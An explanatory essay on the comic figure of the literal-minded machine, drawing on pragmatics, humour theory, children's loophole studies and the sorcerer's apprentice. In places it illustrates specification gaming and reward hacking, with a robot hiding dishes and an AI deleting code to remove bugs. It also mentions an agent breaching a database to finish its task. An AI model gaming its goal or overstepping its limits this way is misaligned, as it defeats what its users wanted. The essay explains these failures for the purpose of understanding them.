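# Literal-minded machines in comedy: literal obedience, escalation and deadpan, and what the jokes taught about AI

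## The comic machine that does exactly what it is told

The literal-minded machine, a stock figure of comedy, is a robot, computer or magical servant that carries out an order exactly as worded, keeps going while the damage mounts, and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Genies and enchanted brooms behaved this way in folklore before computers existed, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to describe a practical worry that a system will meet the goal its makers stated but miss the purpose behind it.

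*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, illustrates literal-mindedness with a four-line dialogue. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first person sees none and asks where it is. The other replies, "In the cells of the eggplant."

Taken literally, the question is whether a place contains water. An eggplant is mostly water, so "yes" is correct. But the asker wanted a drink, so the answer is useless to her. It also misled her, since she kept looking only because she took "yes" to mean that there was something to drink. An online book chapter, Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, calls the reply wrong even though it may be technically true, and adds that the asker could reasonably tell the other person off.

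The eggplant reply can also be a good one. Meaningness imagines a biochemistry laboratory where the asker wants to store a chemical that traces of moisture would ruin, so she needs to be warned about the eggplant. A helpful answerer has to know what the asker is trying to do, and distinguishing a chemical sense of "water" from a drinking sense is not enough. In another version in the chapter, the answerer says yes and then explains that he meant the lemonade, which isn't very strong and which he figured would do. That reply uses "water" loosely but may suit a thirsty person well. Winograd and Flores make the same point with the question "Can pigs have wings?" Genetic engineering leaves the logical possibility open, but anyone who asks seriously has a reason, and a suitable answer has to bear on it.

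*Literal compliance*, then, means doing what the words of a request say while missing or ignoring what the speaker wanted.

### Why requests leave so much out

Asking more carefully does not solve the problem, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan explain in a 2026 essay, *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. Someone who asks a friend for coffee expects a cup from the pot or from a café. The friend will not bring a sack of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although the request ruled out neither. Adding "brewed" and "honestly come by" would still leave out the temperature, the price and the hour of delivery. No request can list every exception, so the listener always has to supply the rest.

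Pragmatics is the study of how listeners use context and shared knowledge to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, gives the example of a master who remarks to a servant, "It's cold in here," and wants the servant to do something about it. Winograd notes that "Noon?" can be a complete request among people who often eat lunch together. He also holds that what satisfies a request depends only on how the speaker and listener interpret it, so they can honestly disagree about whether the job has been done.

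The standard account of how listeners fill the gap comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988), who set it out in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice observed that conversation is usually a cooperative business, and he stated a *cooperative principle*: contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given what the people in it are trying to do. Under this principle he placed four groups of maxims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* summarises. In plain words:

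- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, and don't say what you have no grounds for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

The maxims work because listeners assume that speakers are following them. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other answers, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't mention milk, but the asker assumes that it is relevant and infers that the milk has run out and more is on the way. Grice called a conclusion like this, which a remark implies but does not state, an *implicature*. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. In Grice's example, a driver says he is low on petrol, and a passer-by mentions a station around the corner. The driver infers that it is open, unless the passer-by adds that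 he doesn't know whether it is.

The refrigerator exchange reverses the milk exchange. The "yes" is true, so it obeys the maxim of quality, but it fails on relation because water in an eggplant is no use to a thirsty person. Teaching notes from the University of Washington list several ways a speaker can fail the maxims, including *violating* and *flouting* them. In the usual sense of these terms, a speaker violates a maxim quietly but flouts it openly, expecting the hearer to notice. Someone who gives the eggplant answer as a joke is flouting relation, while someone who gives it to keep the last bottle of water for himself is violating it. The comic machine seems to be doing neither, because as far as it can tell, it has answered the question.

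Grice's scheme also suggests why nobody can fix underspecification by trying harder. Someone who asked a friend for coffee and then ruled out raw beans, theft and delivery in three weeks would be giving far more information than the friend needs, and would sound mad or insulting. Politeness requires speakers to leave such details out, and they can do so because the listener will fill them in.

How listeners manage it is disputed. Some of Grice's critics find the maxims too loosely worked out to explain many cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, while others think the maxims follow from a more general principle of relevance. Computer scientists also ask whether anyone could write the ability down as a procedure. Meaningness argues that there is no general method and that people improvise with whatever the situation offers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research,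 was more hopeful. In a short note of April 1986, *Winograd's vagueness*, he wrote that he especially liked the refrigerator question and conceded that some of the book's examples were a problem for AI's earlier formal methods. He thought that handling them properly would require considerable extensions to non-monotonic reasoning, a family of logics in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Whoever was right, the comic figure works because the audience fills such gaps all day without thinking about it, and so quickly spots a failure to do so.

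### Misalignment and specification gaming

Two terms from AI research describe related failures, and one invented example illustrates both. A family wants clean plates at dinner time. Their kitchen robot accepts one goal, and they choose "no dirty dishes in the kitchen". The robot loses a point for every dirty dish in view of a camera over the sink. For some weeks, loading the dishwasher is the easiest way to avoid losing points, and the family is delighted. When the dishwasher breaks down, the robot gets a perfect score by carrying the dirty plates out to the garden shed, where the camera cannot see them.

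The robot is an *optimizer*, a system that searches for whatever action scores best on a stated goal. What it did with the shed is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving its intended purpose. Researchers often call this *reward hacking* when the objective is a score in training or in a test. *Misalignment* is the broader term for a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. The robot was misaligned from the first day because it was pursuing an empty camera view while the family wanted clean plates, but both aims led to the same behaviour as long as the dishwasher worked.

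Specification gaming and literal compliance overlap, as they do here, but specification gaming concerns a measure, while literal compliance concerns somebody's words. Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, in *Loopholes* (2021), mention algorithms that learned to delete a game to avoid the negative score for losing it. Those algorithms had no verbal instruction to take literally. Some botched tasks are neither specification gaming nor literal compliance. An assistant that fetches the second quarter's figures when its user asked for the third's has made a mistake, as Schneier and Raghavan point out, and a friend who brings hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced has guessed wrong.

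### The parts of the comic pattern

So far the robot has done one silly thing. Suppose the family, not knowing about the shed, has guests that evening and sets the table with the good china. Each plate is dirty after the first forkful, so the robot removes it as the guest begins to eat. Food keeps dirtying the china, so the robot takes the food to the shed as well. Hungry guests would dirty more plates, so it locks the front door against the latecomers. When the father demands to know what is going on, the robot tells him, in the voice it uses for the weather, that the kitchen has been free of dirty dishes for forty minutes.

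This is the full comic pattern, and it has three parts. The robot follows the instruction literally. Its actions form an *escalation*, in which each step follows from the last and the consequences grow. The robot is also *deadpan*, showing no sign that anything is funny, strange or wrong. These parts often appear together, but each also appears alone.

Literal compliance can occur without escalation or deadpan. Bridgers and colleagues describe a girl whose father tells her that it is time to put the tablet down. She puts it down on the table in front of her and keeps playing. Nothing more has to happen, and she may well be grinning.

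Escalation can begin without an order. A dinner guest spills wine on a white rug and drags an armchair over the stain. This exposes a crack in the wall, so he hangs a picture over it, and the nail goes through a water pipe. He hasn't misread any instructions, and he isn't calm. Deadpan can also occur on its own, as when a butler reports in a level tone that the roof has come off. He hasn't misunderstood an order or started a chain of mishaps.

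Some jokes also combine only two of the three parts. The eggplant answer is literal, and most people who retell it imagine a straight face, but it stops after one step. The enchanted broom of the sorcerer's apprentice is harder to classify. It fetches water to fill a cistern, as the apprentice wanted, but keeps going until the house floods. Schneier and Raghavan therefore group it with servants that do the right thing but cause damage around them, like an AI agent that books the flight its user asked for by breaking into the airline's database, rather than with servants that misread a request. One could reply that the broom is literal, since the apprentice never told it to stop when the cistern was full. Schneier and Raghavan themselves allow that a machine can both misread a request and overdo it in a single botched task.

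### Three kinds of literal servant

Literal compliance doesn't show what a servant understood, and the stories differ a good deal on that point. Three people might give the eggplant answer and each have understood something different.

A newcomer who knows chemistry but has never been thirsty might give this literal response in good faith. He is an *uncomprehending servant*, who does not understand the intention behind the words. He would be glad to learn about drinking if the asker explained it.

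A clerk might see that the asker wants a drink and still answer only the question as worded, because his job is only to answer questions. He gains nothing by it. He is an *indifferent servant*, one who understands the intention and does not care. The genie of folklore fits this type as Schneier and Raghavan describe it, bound to obey and indifferent to whether the wish was wise. It is the usual servant in the *wish tale*, in which a power grants a request as worded and the wisher regrets it.

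A brother who has hidden the last bottle of water behind the eggplant might also say "yes", and enjoy it. He is a *loophole-seeker*, someone who understands the intention but exploits the wording. A *loophole* is a deliberately chosen reading of a request that the words allow but the speaker did not intend, like the one the girl with the tablet found.

Using a loophole takes more understanding than obeying. A child has to work out what her father wants, compare it with what she wants, and find a reading of his words that serves her but still passes for compliance. Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 parents about 425 children aged three to eighteen, and the parents said that 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. On average, the behaviour began between the ages of five and six, peaked at seven or eight, and tapered off around nine or ten. The parents were relying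 on memory and may have missed subtler cases, but the timing fits other research on when children begin to reason about what other people stand to gain or lose. In a companion experiment, 55 adults read short scenes and judged that a child who used a loophole would get into less trouble than one who plainly disobeyed, and that the parent would find the loophole funnier than either disobedience or obedience.

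An onlooker often cannot tell from a single incident which kind of servant is at work, but can tell from the pattern of errors over many incidents. The loophole-seeker's misreadings tend to benefit him, and he understands instructions perfectly well when the plain meaning suits him. The uncomprehending servant goes wrong wherever his knowledge runs out, even when this is to his own disadvantage. The indifferent servant follows the wording whether the result is excellent or disastrous for the person who gave the order.

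These servants also need different remedies. Explanation helps the one who doesn't understand, but not the indifferent one, who already knew what was meant. With a loophole-seeker, careful drafting may even make things worse, because each new clause gives him more wording to exploit. His master has to change what the servant wants or what he can get away with. A deadpan manner hides which kind of servant the master has. Her father would know at once from the girl's grin that she had understood him, but a machine with a level voice and no face leaves the audience to decide what, if anything, it has understood.

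Writers on AI have classified real systems differently. Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the machines of the day did not misunderstand on purpose, any more than a collapsing bridge is being lazy. That rules out the loophole-seeker and, strictly speaking, any motive. Five years later, Schneier and Raghavan described AI agents as tireless, inventive and "indifferent" to any difference between a user's instruction and the intention behind it. Read literally, this puts the agents with the genie, who understands the intention but does not care about it. But "indifferent" can also describe something that understands nothing, such as the weather.

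## Why carrying out an order to the letter is funny

An audience can laugh at a literal-minded machine without deciding what the machine has understood. In the last season of *Silicon Valley*, HBO's comedy about a software start-up (2014–2019), the engineer Gilfoyle uses his AI, Son of Anton, to remove the bugs from the company's code. It does so by deleting the software. Gilfoyle supposes that deleting everything was the most efficient way to get rid of the bugs, and adds that the AI was technically right.

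Losing a company's software is a disaster, so we need to explain why people laugh at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes incongruity theory as the dominant account of humour in philosophy and psychology. On this theory, we laugh at a mismatch between what a situation leads us to expect and what we perceive. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who advised speakers to set up an expectation and then break it. His example was a line from a comedy about a man walking along with chilblains beneath his feet, where the audience expected sandals.

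### An expectation that comes to nothing

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known statement of this idea in 1790, when he wrote that laughter arises from "the sudden transformation of a strained expectation into nothing". In his example, an Indian guest at an Englishman's table in Surat cries out in astonishment when a newly opened bottle of ale foams over. When the Englishman asks what is so surprising, the guest replies that he isn't surprised that the foam came out, but wonders how anyone got it in.

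Kant insisted that the expectation must turn into nothing, not into its positive opposite. In another of his jokes, a rich man's heir wants a solemn funeral but complains that the more he pays his mourners to look sad, the more cheerful they look.

The order to Son of Anton fits the formula rather well. It leads the audience to expect working software, and the empty disk reduces that expectation to nothing. If the AI had doubled the number of bugs instead, the result would have been the positive opposite of what the audience expected, and merely annoying.

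A disk failure would also fit Kant's formula, since it would have ended the hope of working software just as suddenly, but few viewers would have laughed at it. The formula leaves out that Gilfoyle had, in a way, asked for what he got.

### A thing that fits the concept and doesn't belong there

Arthur Schopenhauer thought Kant's theory so plainly wrong that he declined to refute it. In *The World as Will and Idea* (English edition, 1909), he argued that people laugh when they suddenly see that a thing fits a concept in one respect but not in another, more important one. He thought they laugh harder when the mismatch is larger and less expected.

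He believed that anyone could lay out a joke as a syllogism, with a major premise that nobody disputes and a minor premise that nobody saw coming. The conclusion follows only by a sort of sophistry. For Son of Anton it would run like this:

- Whatever leaves the code free of bugs carries out the order.
- Deleting the code leaves it free of bugs.
- So deleting the code carries out the order.

Anyone hearing the first line would accept it, because they are thinking of code that still exists. The second line introduces a case that fits the words but that no engineer had in mind. By this explanation, a burned-out disk isn't funny, since nobody offers it as a way of obeying.

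Several of Schopenhauer's examples involve rules. A theatre audience in Paris howled for the "Marseillaise" until a police officer in uniform came on stage and explained that the theatre could perform only what was on the playbill. Someone asked whether the officer was on the playbill. In Berlin the actor Unzelmann, whom the theatre had strictly forbidden to improvise, rode a horse on stage, and it defecated. Unzelmann asked the horse whether it didn't know that improvising was forbidden.

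In both stories somebody notices an odd case and deliberately brings it under the rule. Schopenhauer called this wit. When someone instead starts from the rule and applies it to whatever turns up, he called the result absurdity, or folly if it leads to action. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, prison guards let a convict play cards with them, then catch him cheating and throw him out. They apply the rule that bad companions should be thrown out, forgetting that they are supposed to keep him in.

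He also explained why such a sight gives pleasure. Perceiving is easy and immediate, while reasoning from concepts takes effort and brings most of our worries with it, so people enjoy seeing "this strict, untiring, troublesome governess, the reason" proved wrong by a plain fact. This explanation is speculative, and odd for anyone who enjoys reasoning, but it fits the literal servant. The guards' rule is perfectly respectable, yet following it sets their prisoner free.

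### The pedant as a literal machine

In the first volume of the same work, titled *The World as Will and Presentation* in a recent English version, Schopenhauer counts pedantry as a form of folly. He says the pedant doesn't trust his own understanding to see what is right in a particular case, so he relies on general rules and clings to form and wording instead of attending to the matter itself. Because general rules can't fit the endless variety of real cases, he keeps going wrong in company, in art and even in his efforts to behave well.

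In the second volume Schopenhauer gives a logical reason why this must happen. Any principle drawn from experience holds only approximately. "Ruminants have no front incisors" is a sound enough rule, but it fails for camels. When someone chains several such rules together, two of them may meet exactly where the exception lies, which leaves the whole argument without support.

Other writers on humour also told stories about pedants, but used them to illustrate different theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Søren Kierkegaard told of a baker who refuses a beggar woman because he has already had to send someone else away with nothing, and one cannot give to everybody. Sigmund Freud borrowed Mark Twain's story about a brother who was building a road when a charge of dynamite went off early and blew him into the sky. He landed far from the site, and his employer docked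 him half a day's pay for being absent from his place of work.

The paymaster applies his rule as a machine might. Not paying workers for hours away from the site is fair on most days, but the explosion creates a case that the rule's wording covers and its purpose doesn't, and he follows the wording. The story doesn't require him to be cruel. Son of Anton follows the wording of its instruction about the bugs in the same way, and so did the kitchen robot that carried the dirty plates to the shed.

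The pedant, though, has an understanding that he declines to use, and somebody could point out the smoke to him. A machine may have no such understanding, in which case its literalism isn't timidity and scolding won't cure it. Pedants also tend to pick their own rules, whereas the comic machine gets its rule from somebody else, so the person who gave the order shares the folly. Henri Bergson's *Laughter* (1900) deals with the reverse likeness, people who behave like machines.

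### Surprise, and then a rule that makes sense of it

Schopenhauer describes what a listener sees in a joke but says little about the order of the listener's thoughts. The American psychologist Jerry Suls proposed a sequence in 1972. The listener follows the story and predicts how it will go on. The ending contradicts his prediction and surprises him. He then treats the ending as a problem and looks for a rule that would make it follow from what came before. He laughs if he finds one and is only puzzled if he doesn't.

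A viewer of *Silicon Valley* works through the joke in a second or two. An AI is working on the bugs, so the viewer expects fewer bugs and a better product. Instead, the software vanishes. The viewer looks for a connection and realizes that a program that doesn't exist has no bugs. Gilfoyle's comment about efficiency explains the logic to anyone who hasn't worked it out.

The model predicts which changes would spoil the joke. If Son of Anton had fixed the code line by line, nobody would have been surprised or laughed. If it had responded to the bugs by ordering forty umbrellas, viewers would have been surprised but could not have found a rule that leads from bugs to umbrellas. Thomas Schultz, another psychologist of the 1970s, called an incongruity that nobody can resolve "nonsense" rather than humour. He thought that children begin to demand a resolution after about the age of seven.

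More recent work also gives weight to the second stage. *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that researchers found people enjoy comedy more when they can take it in easily, largely because ease helps them make sense of the incongruity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other theorists accept the puzzle-solving picture for only some humour. Literal compliance shows why they might hesitate. The viewer finds a rule that explains how deletion could count as obedience, but deletion is still absurd, and the viewer can enjoy that absurdity even after solving the puzzle.

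In *Semantic Mechanisms of Humor* (1985), the linguist Victor Raskin tried to specify what clashes in a joke. He used the word *script* for what people know about a typical situation, such as visiting a doctor. He proposed that a text is a joke if it is compatible, wholly or partly, with two different scripts that are opposed to each other. In his stock example, a patient with a bad chest whispers at the door to ask whether the doctor is at home. "No," whispers the doctor's young and pretty wife, "come right in." Almost everything in the exchange fits both a medical visit and, on second reading, an affair.

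The order given to Son of Anton, "Get rid of the bugs", also fits two scripts. One is repair, in which someone removes a fault in order to keep the thing that had it, and the other is clearance, in which someone empties the place. The two are opposed because repair saves the program and clearance destroys it. The engineer has repair in mind and thinks the value of the software is too obvious to mention. Raskin's analysis, like Grice's account of conversation, therefore leads us to examine what the engineer took for granted.

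### What children's loopholes add

None of this shows that real people laugh more at literal compliance than at other ways of disappointing someone. The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which 55 adults judged children's loopholes. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021), the fuller report of that work, gives the figures for humour. Each story had three possible endings, in which the child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. In one story, a mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, and in the loophole ending her daughter heaps the toys on the bed.

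The adults rated how funny the parent would find each ending, from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). Loopholes scored 0.65 points higher than obedience and 0.77 points higher than refusal. In a pilot study, an experimenter read three of the stories over a video call to each of 20 children aged four to ten. The children smiled or laughed at 8 of the 20 loopholes, 1 of the 20 obedient endings and 1 of the 20 refusals.

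A child who says no disappoints the parent more thoroughly than one who finds a loophole. If a broken expectation were enough to make something funny, refusal should be at least as funny as the loophole, unless parents have simply come to expect it. But refusal lacks the partial fit that Schopenhauer asked for, whereas the toys on the bed do satisfy the mother in one respect.

This evidence has obvious weaknesses. The adults were guessing how amused a fictional parent would be, which may differ from how amused they were themselves. Twenty children is a very small group, and an experimenter who reads aloud can prompt a smile with her tone of voice. *Learning Loopholes*, a larger 2025 paper in the journal *Child Development*, partly addresses these problems. It reports four studies with 733 participants, and one of the studies presented similar stories to 108 children aged four to nine. In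 one story, a father tells Bo that it is time to get in the tub, and Bo climbs into the empty tub with his toys. The children found loopholes funnier than either obedience or refusal, according to BOLD, an online publication about child development.

Suls's model also predicts that a child too young to see the technicality should be less amused, because the child has no rule with which to resolve the surprise. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* reports that in the 2025 work, four-year-olds thought a loophole would bring as much trouble as outright refusal, while children from five to eight treated it more as getting off on a technicality. In the 2021 pilot, all eight of the older children who answered expected parents to find a loophole funnier than a refusal, compared with four of the six younger ones. This fits Suls's prediction, but the sample is far too small to confirm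 it.

Cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman, whose son's trick with a device started the research, told BOLD that loopholes are obviously funny, but that why they are funny is "a big mystery". The explanation offered there is that a loophole combines cooperating and not cooperating in one act, much as a pun combines two incompatible meanings in one word. For example, if parents tell a child to hold hands when crossing the road and he holds his own hand, he is doing both. These are Raskin's two opposed scripts, in an action instead of a text.

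Carrying out an order to the letter can stop being funny when it involves a moral wrong. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults. Half read harmless cases, such as one in which a man is told by his housemate not to bounce a basketball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. These readers thought the person giving the order would find such loopholes about 1.1 points funnier, on a scale from 0 to 10, than either obedience or refusal. The other half read cases involving a moral wrong, such as one in which Finn takes a parcel from a neighbour's porch, a friend tells him to put it back, and he does so but steals a different one. Readers thought these loopholes would be no funnier to the person giving the order than obedience or refusal.

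Finn's theft fits the friend's words as well as the basketball in the living room fits the housemate's, but it doesn't make people laugh. A partial fit is therefore not enough. In 1779 James Beattie became the first philosopher to analyse humour in terms of incongruity. He wrote that an incongruity will not amuse when it comes with an emotion "of greater authority", such as moral disapproval, fear, pity, indignation or disgust. Some psychologists now define humour as requiring a *benign violation*, something that is wrong and acceptable at once.

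### Whether the servant has to mean it

The people in these experiments chose to exploit loopholes, but a machine may take an order literally without meaning to. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, which compared language models with children, treats talk of AI exploiting loopholes as an anthropomorphization. A result about children may therefore not apply to Son of Anton, depending on how much of the humor came from the children being deliberately cheeky.

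Till Eulenspiegel is a clear example of a servant who takes orders literally on purpose. He is the trickster hero of a German book of comic tales printed in Strasbourg early in the sixteenth century, and he wanders from town to town working for craftsmen. A baker in Brunswick hires him and leaves him to bake overnight. When Eulenspiegel asks what to bake, the baker, annoyed that a journeyman needs to ask, sarcastically tells him to bake owls and monkeys. By morning, Eulenspiegel has filled the bakehouse with owls and monkeys made of dough. The baker makes him pay for the dough, and Eulenspiegel sells the animals at a profit.

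Goethe remarked that all the main jokes in the Eulenspiegel book depend on everybody else speaking figuratively and Eulenspiegel taking them literally. Eulenspiegel is plainly a loophole-seeker, since his misunderstandings tend to cost his masters money. Schopenhauer thought such a jester is a wit dressed as a fool, who knows that the case doesn't belong under the concept, puts it there anyway, and then pretends to be surprised.

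Suppose a baking robot had heard the same sneer and produced the same owls. The loaves would match the baker's words just as exactly and still not be what he wanted. The viewer would feel the same surprise and find the same rule, and the script of giving an order would still clash with the script of dismissing a silly question. The robot's version has everything the incongruity theorists describe, and it would probably still be funny.

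Children's literature provides a rough test of this. Amelia Bedelia, the housemaid in a series of American picture books that Peggy Parish began in 1963, is told to dress a chicken and puts clothes on it. She is entirely sincere and eager to please, and the books have amused children for decades. She is an uncomprehending servant in the sense used above, and an incongruity theorist can explain why she is funny without giving her a motive.

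Who knows both meanings of the order depends on the motive. Eulenspiegel knows both, and part of the pleasure is watching him pretend to know only one. With Amelia Bedelia or the robot, only the audience knows both, so the comparison with puns is imperfect. A child who climbs into the dry tub is both cooperating and not cooperating, but a robot that understands nothing of its master's wishes is cooperating as fully as it can, and only an onlooker can see that the cooperation has failed.

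Some of the amusement in the loophole studies probably came from the cheek. Bridgers and colleagues quote parents who laughed at their children's loopholes and put it down to "added brainpower". A reader who admires a child's cunning may rate the act a fraction of a point funnier, and a machine that blundered into the same act would not get that extra fraction. The sample stories state only what the child or adult did, and leave the reader to infer that it was deliberate. Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 experiment told some readers that the act was an honest mistake, or that a machine had done it, so the experiments can't show how much the cunning added. The figure of 0.65 therefore applies only to children with their parents, and the case that literal-minded machines are funny rests on jokes and stories that have worked.

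### Laughing at somebody

In the story of the dough owls, somebody looks a fool, which incongruity theory tends to overlook. For about two thousand years, most Western writers on laughter thought this was central to what makes people laugh. Plato held that people are ridiculous when they don't know themselves, such as when they think they are richer or wiser than they are. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called laughter the expression of "sudden glory", which people feel when they do something that pleases them or when they see a defect in someone else and compare themselves favourably with that person. In the twentieth century this view became known as the *superiority theory*.

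Superiority theory easily explains the Son of Anton joke. Most viewers of *Silicon Valley* could not debug a program, but all of them know better than to delete it. For a moment they are cleverer than an artificial intelligence, and they may also feel cleverer than Gilfoyle, the vain and formidable programmer who trusted it. The theory also explains why the comic machine so often has an arrogant owner, which incongruity theorists have no particular reason to expect.

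Francis Hutcheson attacked Hobbes's view in 1750, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his objections. He argued that people can laugh without feeling superior, because they laugh at odd figures of speech when there is nobody to look down on. He quoted a comic poem in which the dawn turns from black to red like a boiled lobster. He also argued that feeling superior is not enough to make people laugh. A gentleman in a coach who passes ragged beggars knows he is better off, but he is more likely to weep than laugh.

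His remark about animals bears most directly on machines. He observed that dogs and monkeys amuse us when they show some ingenuity close to our own, but not when they do duller things that put them much further below us. Hobbes's theory would predict the reverse. Similarly, nobody laughs at a thermostat, though it is far stupider than Son of Anton. A machine is funny when it comes close to understanding and then misses. A defender of Hobbes could fairly reply that people only compare themselves with near rivals, but then the laugh still depends on the close resemblance.

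The loophole results are also awkward for the superiority theory. Parents report laughing when a six-year-old outmanoeuvres them, though they have little reason to feel superior at that moment. A superiority theorist could say that the parents are proud of the child, or that readers of the story are laughing at the parent. Both answers are possible, but they let the theorist pick a loser after hearing the joke. Stories about literal-minded servants offer many losers to pick from. Readers laugh with Eulenspiegel at the baker, fondly at Amelia Bedelia, and at Son of Anton, Gilfoyle or both. The target changes from one story to the next, but in each story someone or something follows the words of an order without doing what was wanted.

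That is a reason to treat incongruity as the better guide to where the laugh comes, and superiority as something that affects its tone. The two are harder to separate in practice than the philosophers hoped. Kant denied that the story of the ale amuses us because we think ourselves cleverer than the ignorant guest. But the guest is an Indian at an Englishman's table in Surat, and a European is telling the story, so a modern reader may not believe him. Schopenhauer thought his own theory could explain why being laughed at hurts, because the victim learns from the laugh that his ideas of things do not match the things. This is true of someone whose order has just gone wrong, which is why the laugh hurts them.

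### Is "incongruity" too elastic to test?

Critics have long complained that the word "incongruity" covers too much, since almost any event clashes with something. A theorist with some ingenuity can find a mismatch in any joke that works, and can explain a joke that falls flat by saying that the mismatch was too slight or too great, or that some stronger feeling got in the way. The classic versions of the theory also disagree about what has to clash. Kant describes a clash between an expectation and its outcome, while Schopenhauer describes one between a concept and a perceived thing, and a situation can fit either description without fitting the other.

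A Scientific American article by researchers who generate meaningless words to study whether violated expectations are funny gives a small example of the trouble. Strings that brought rude words to mind did well. The researchers concede that one could call this a different kind of violated expectation, since nobody expects rude words in a serious scientific study. But one could also have found a kind of violated expectation to explain the opposite result.

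A surprise can also be tragic or joyful without being funny, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) pointed out. The philosopher Michael Clark tried to narrow the definition by requiring that a person enjoy the incongruity at least partly for its own sake. Mike W. Martin answered with a counterexample, Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*. Oedipus vows to do whatever it takes to bring the killer of King Laius to justice, and the audience, knowing that he is the killer, may relish the mismatch without being amused. The structure is close to that of a literal-compliance joke, because the vow applies to Oedipus himself, whom he never thought to exclude.

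The best way to answer the complaint is to set the expectation before anyone laughs. Lambert Deckers did this by asking people to lift a series of objects that looked identical. The first several weighed the same, so people expected the next one to as well, but it was much heavier or lighter. Most people laughed, though nobody had told a joke and there was no one to feel superior to. Deckers had also decided in advance what would count as incongruous. The loophole experiments have a similar advantage, because the request stays the same and only the response varies.

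Particular versions of the theory can fail under conditions like these, and some have. The scores for refusal count against the view that any broken expectation is enough. The view that a partial fit is enough fails in the case of Finn and the second parcel. Beattie's defence, that a stronger emotion crowded out the amusement, would be a mere excuse if nobody could measure that emotion separately. Parece and colleagues did ask about it, and readers expected the speaker to be about two points more upset, on the scale from 0 to 10, by a loophole that involved a moral wrong than by a harmless one. The researchers did not set out to show that the upset removed the humour, and their design cannot show it, because the two sets of stories also differed in other ways.

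## How a misunderstanding escalates

The joke about Son of Anton ends after one step, when it deletes the software and the damage is complete. Many other comic servants keep going, sometimes because their orders don't say when to stop and sometimes because the master's corrections misfire just as the first order did. A small job can grow to involve everything within reach, and an impossible one can bring in more and more helpers.

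### The pestle, the broom and the axe

In the oldest known version of the sorcerer's apprentice, the enchanted object is a pestle. The story comes from Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a second-century Greek satire on people who tell tall stories, which A. M. Harmon translated into English in 1921. A man called Eucrates recalls travelling in Egypt with a holy man, Pancrates, who needed no servants. At each stop, Pancrates dressed up a door bar, a broom or a pestle and cast a spell that sent it to draw water, buy food and cook. Another spell turned it back into wood.

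Eucrates hid in a dark place and overheard the first spell, which was three syllables long. The next day, while Pancrates was out, he tried the spell on the pestle and told it to carry water. When the jar was full he ordered it to stop and be a pestle again, but it kept carrying water until it flooded the house. He cut it in two with an axe, but each half became a servant and picked up a jar.

Lucian's narrator, a sceptic who has already spent the evening listening to stories about ghosts and walking statues, calls such tales "buncombe". Before he can object, another guest asks Eucrates whether he can still turn a pestle into a man. Eucrates says he can do only half the trick, because he still can't turn the man back into a pestle.

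In 1797 Goethe retold the story in *Der Zauberlehrling*, a ballad narrated by the apprentice. The pestle becomes an old broom, and the water is for a bath. Goethe's apprentice has forgotten the word that stops the broom, whereas Eucrates never heard it. He accuses the broom of spite, complains about the look on its face and calls it a creature from hell, although it is still doing the job he gave it. In Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), the apprentice is Mickey Mouse, who falls asleep while the broom works and wakes up afloat. He chops the broom into splinters with an axe, and every splinter grows into a new broom with its own buckets.

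In both Lucian and Goethe, the apprentice eventually tells his servant in plain words to stop, but it keeps working. Lucian's pestle had obeyed plain words when the apprentice ordered it to carry water, yet only the correct spell will stop it. He can therefore get into trouble without knowing enough to get out of it.

The axe makes things much worse. If, for example, the pestle carries a ten-litre jar and makes a trip every two minutes, it brings in 300 litres an hour, enough to cover a floor of 30 square metres to a depth of one centimetre. That is a nuisance, but the rate stays constant until the axe splits the pestle into two carriers and doubles it to 600 litres an hour.

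If Eucrates had kept chopping, cutting every carrier in two every ten minutes, he would have struck 63 blows by the end of the hour and would have had 64 carriers. They would have brought in 3,150 litres, enough to cover the floor to a depth of more than ten centimetres. In the next ten minutes they would have brought another 3,200 litres, more than in the whole hour before. Eucrates and Goethe's apprentice both stop after one blow, whereas Mickey creates all his extra carriers at once. A hundred splinters would bring in 30,000 litres in an hour, enough to cover the same floor to a depth of a metre.

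The servant carries water at a steady pace throughout, but the water arrives faster because a frightened man is trying to stop the servant.

### Why a full cauldron isn't enough

A better-written order may not solve the problem. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares used Mickey's broom to argue that even "fill the cauldron", which has an end point that "keep fetching water" lacks, can produce a flood. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with making advanced AI safe.

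Soares treats the broom as an optimizer with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote out the rule in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. The utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water adds no utility, so the broom seems to have no reason to overfill the cauldron.

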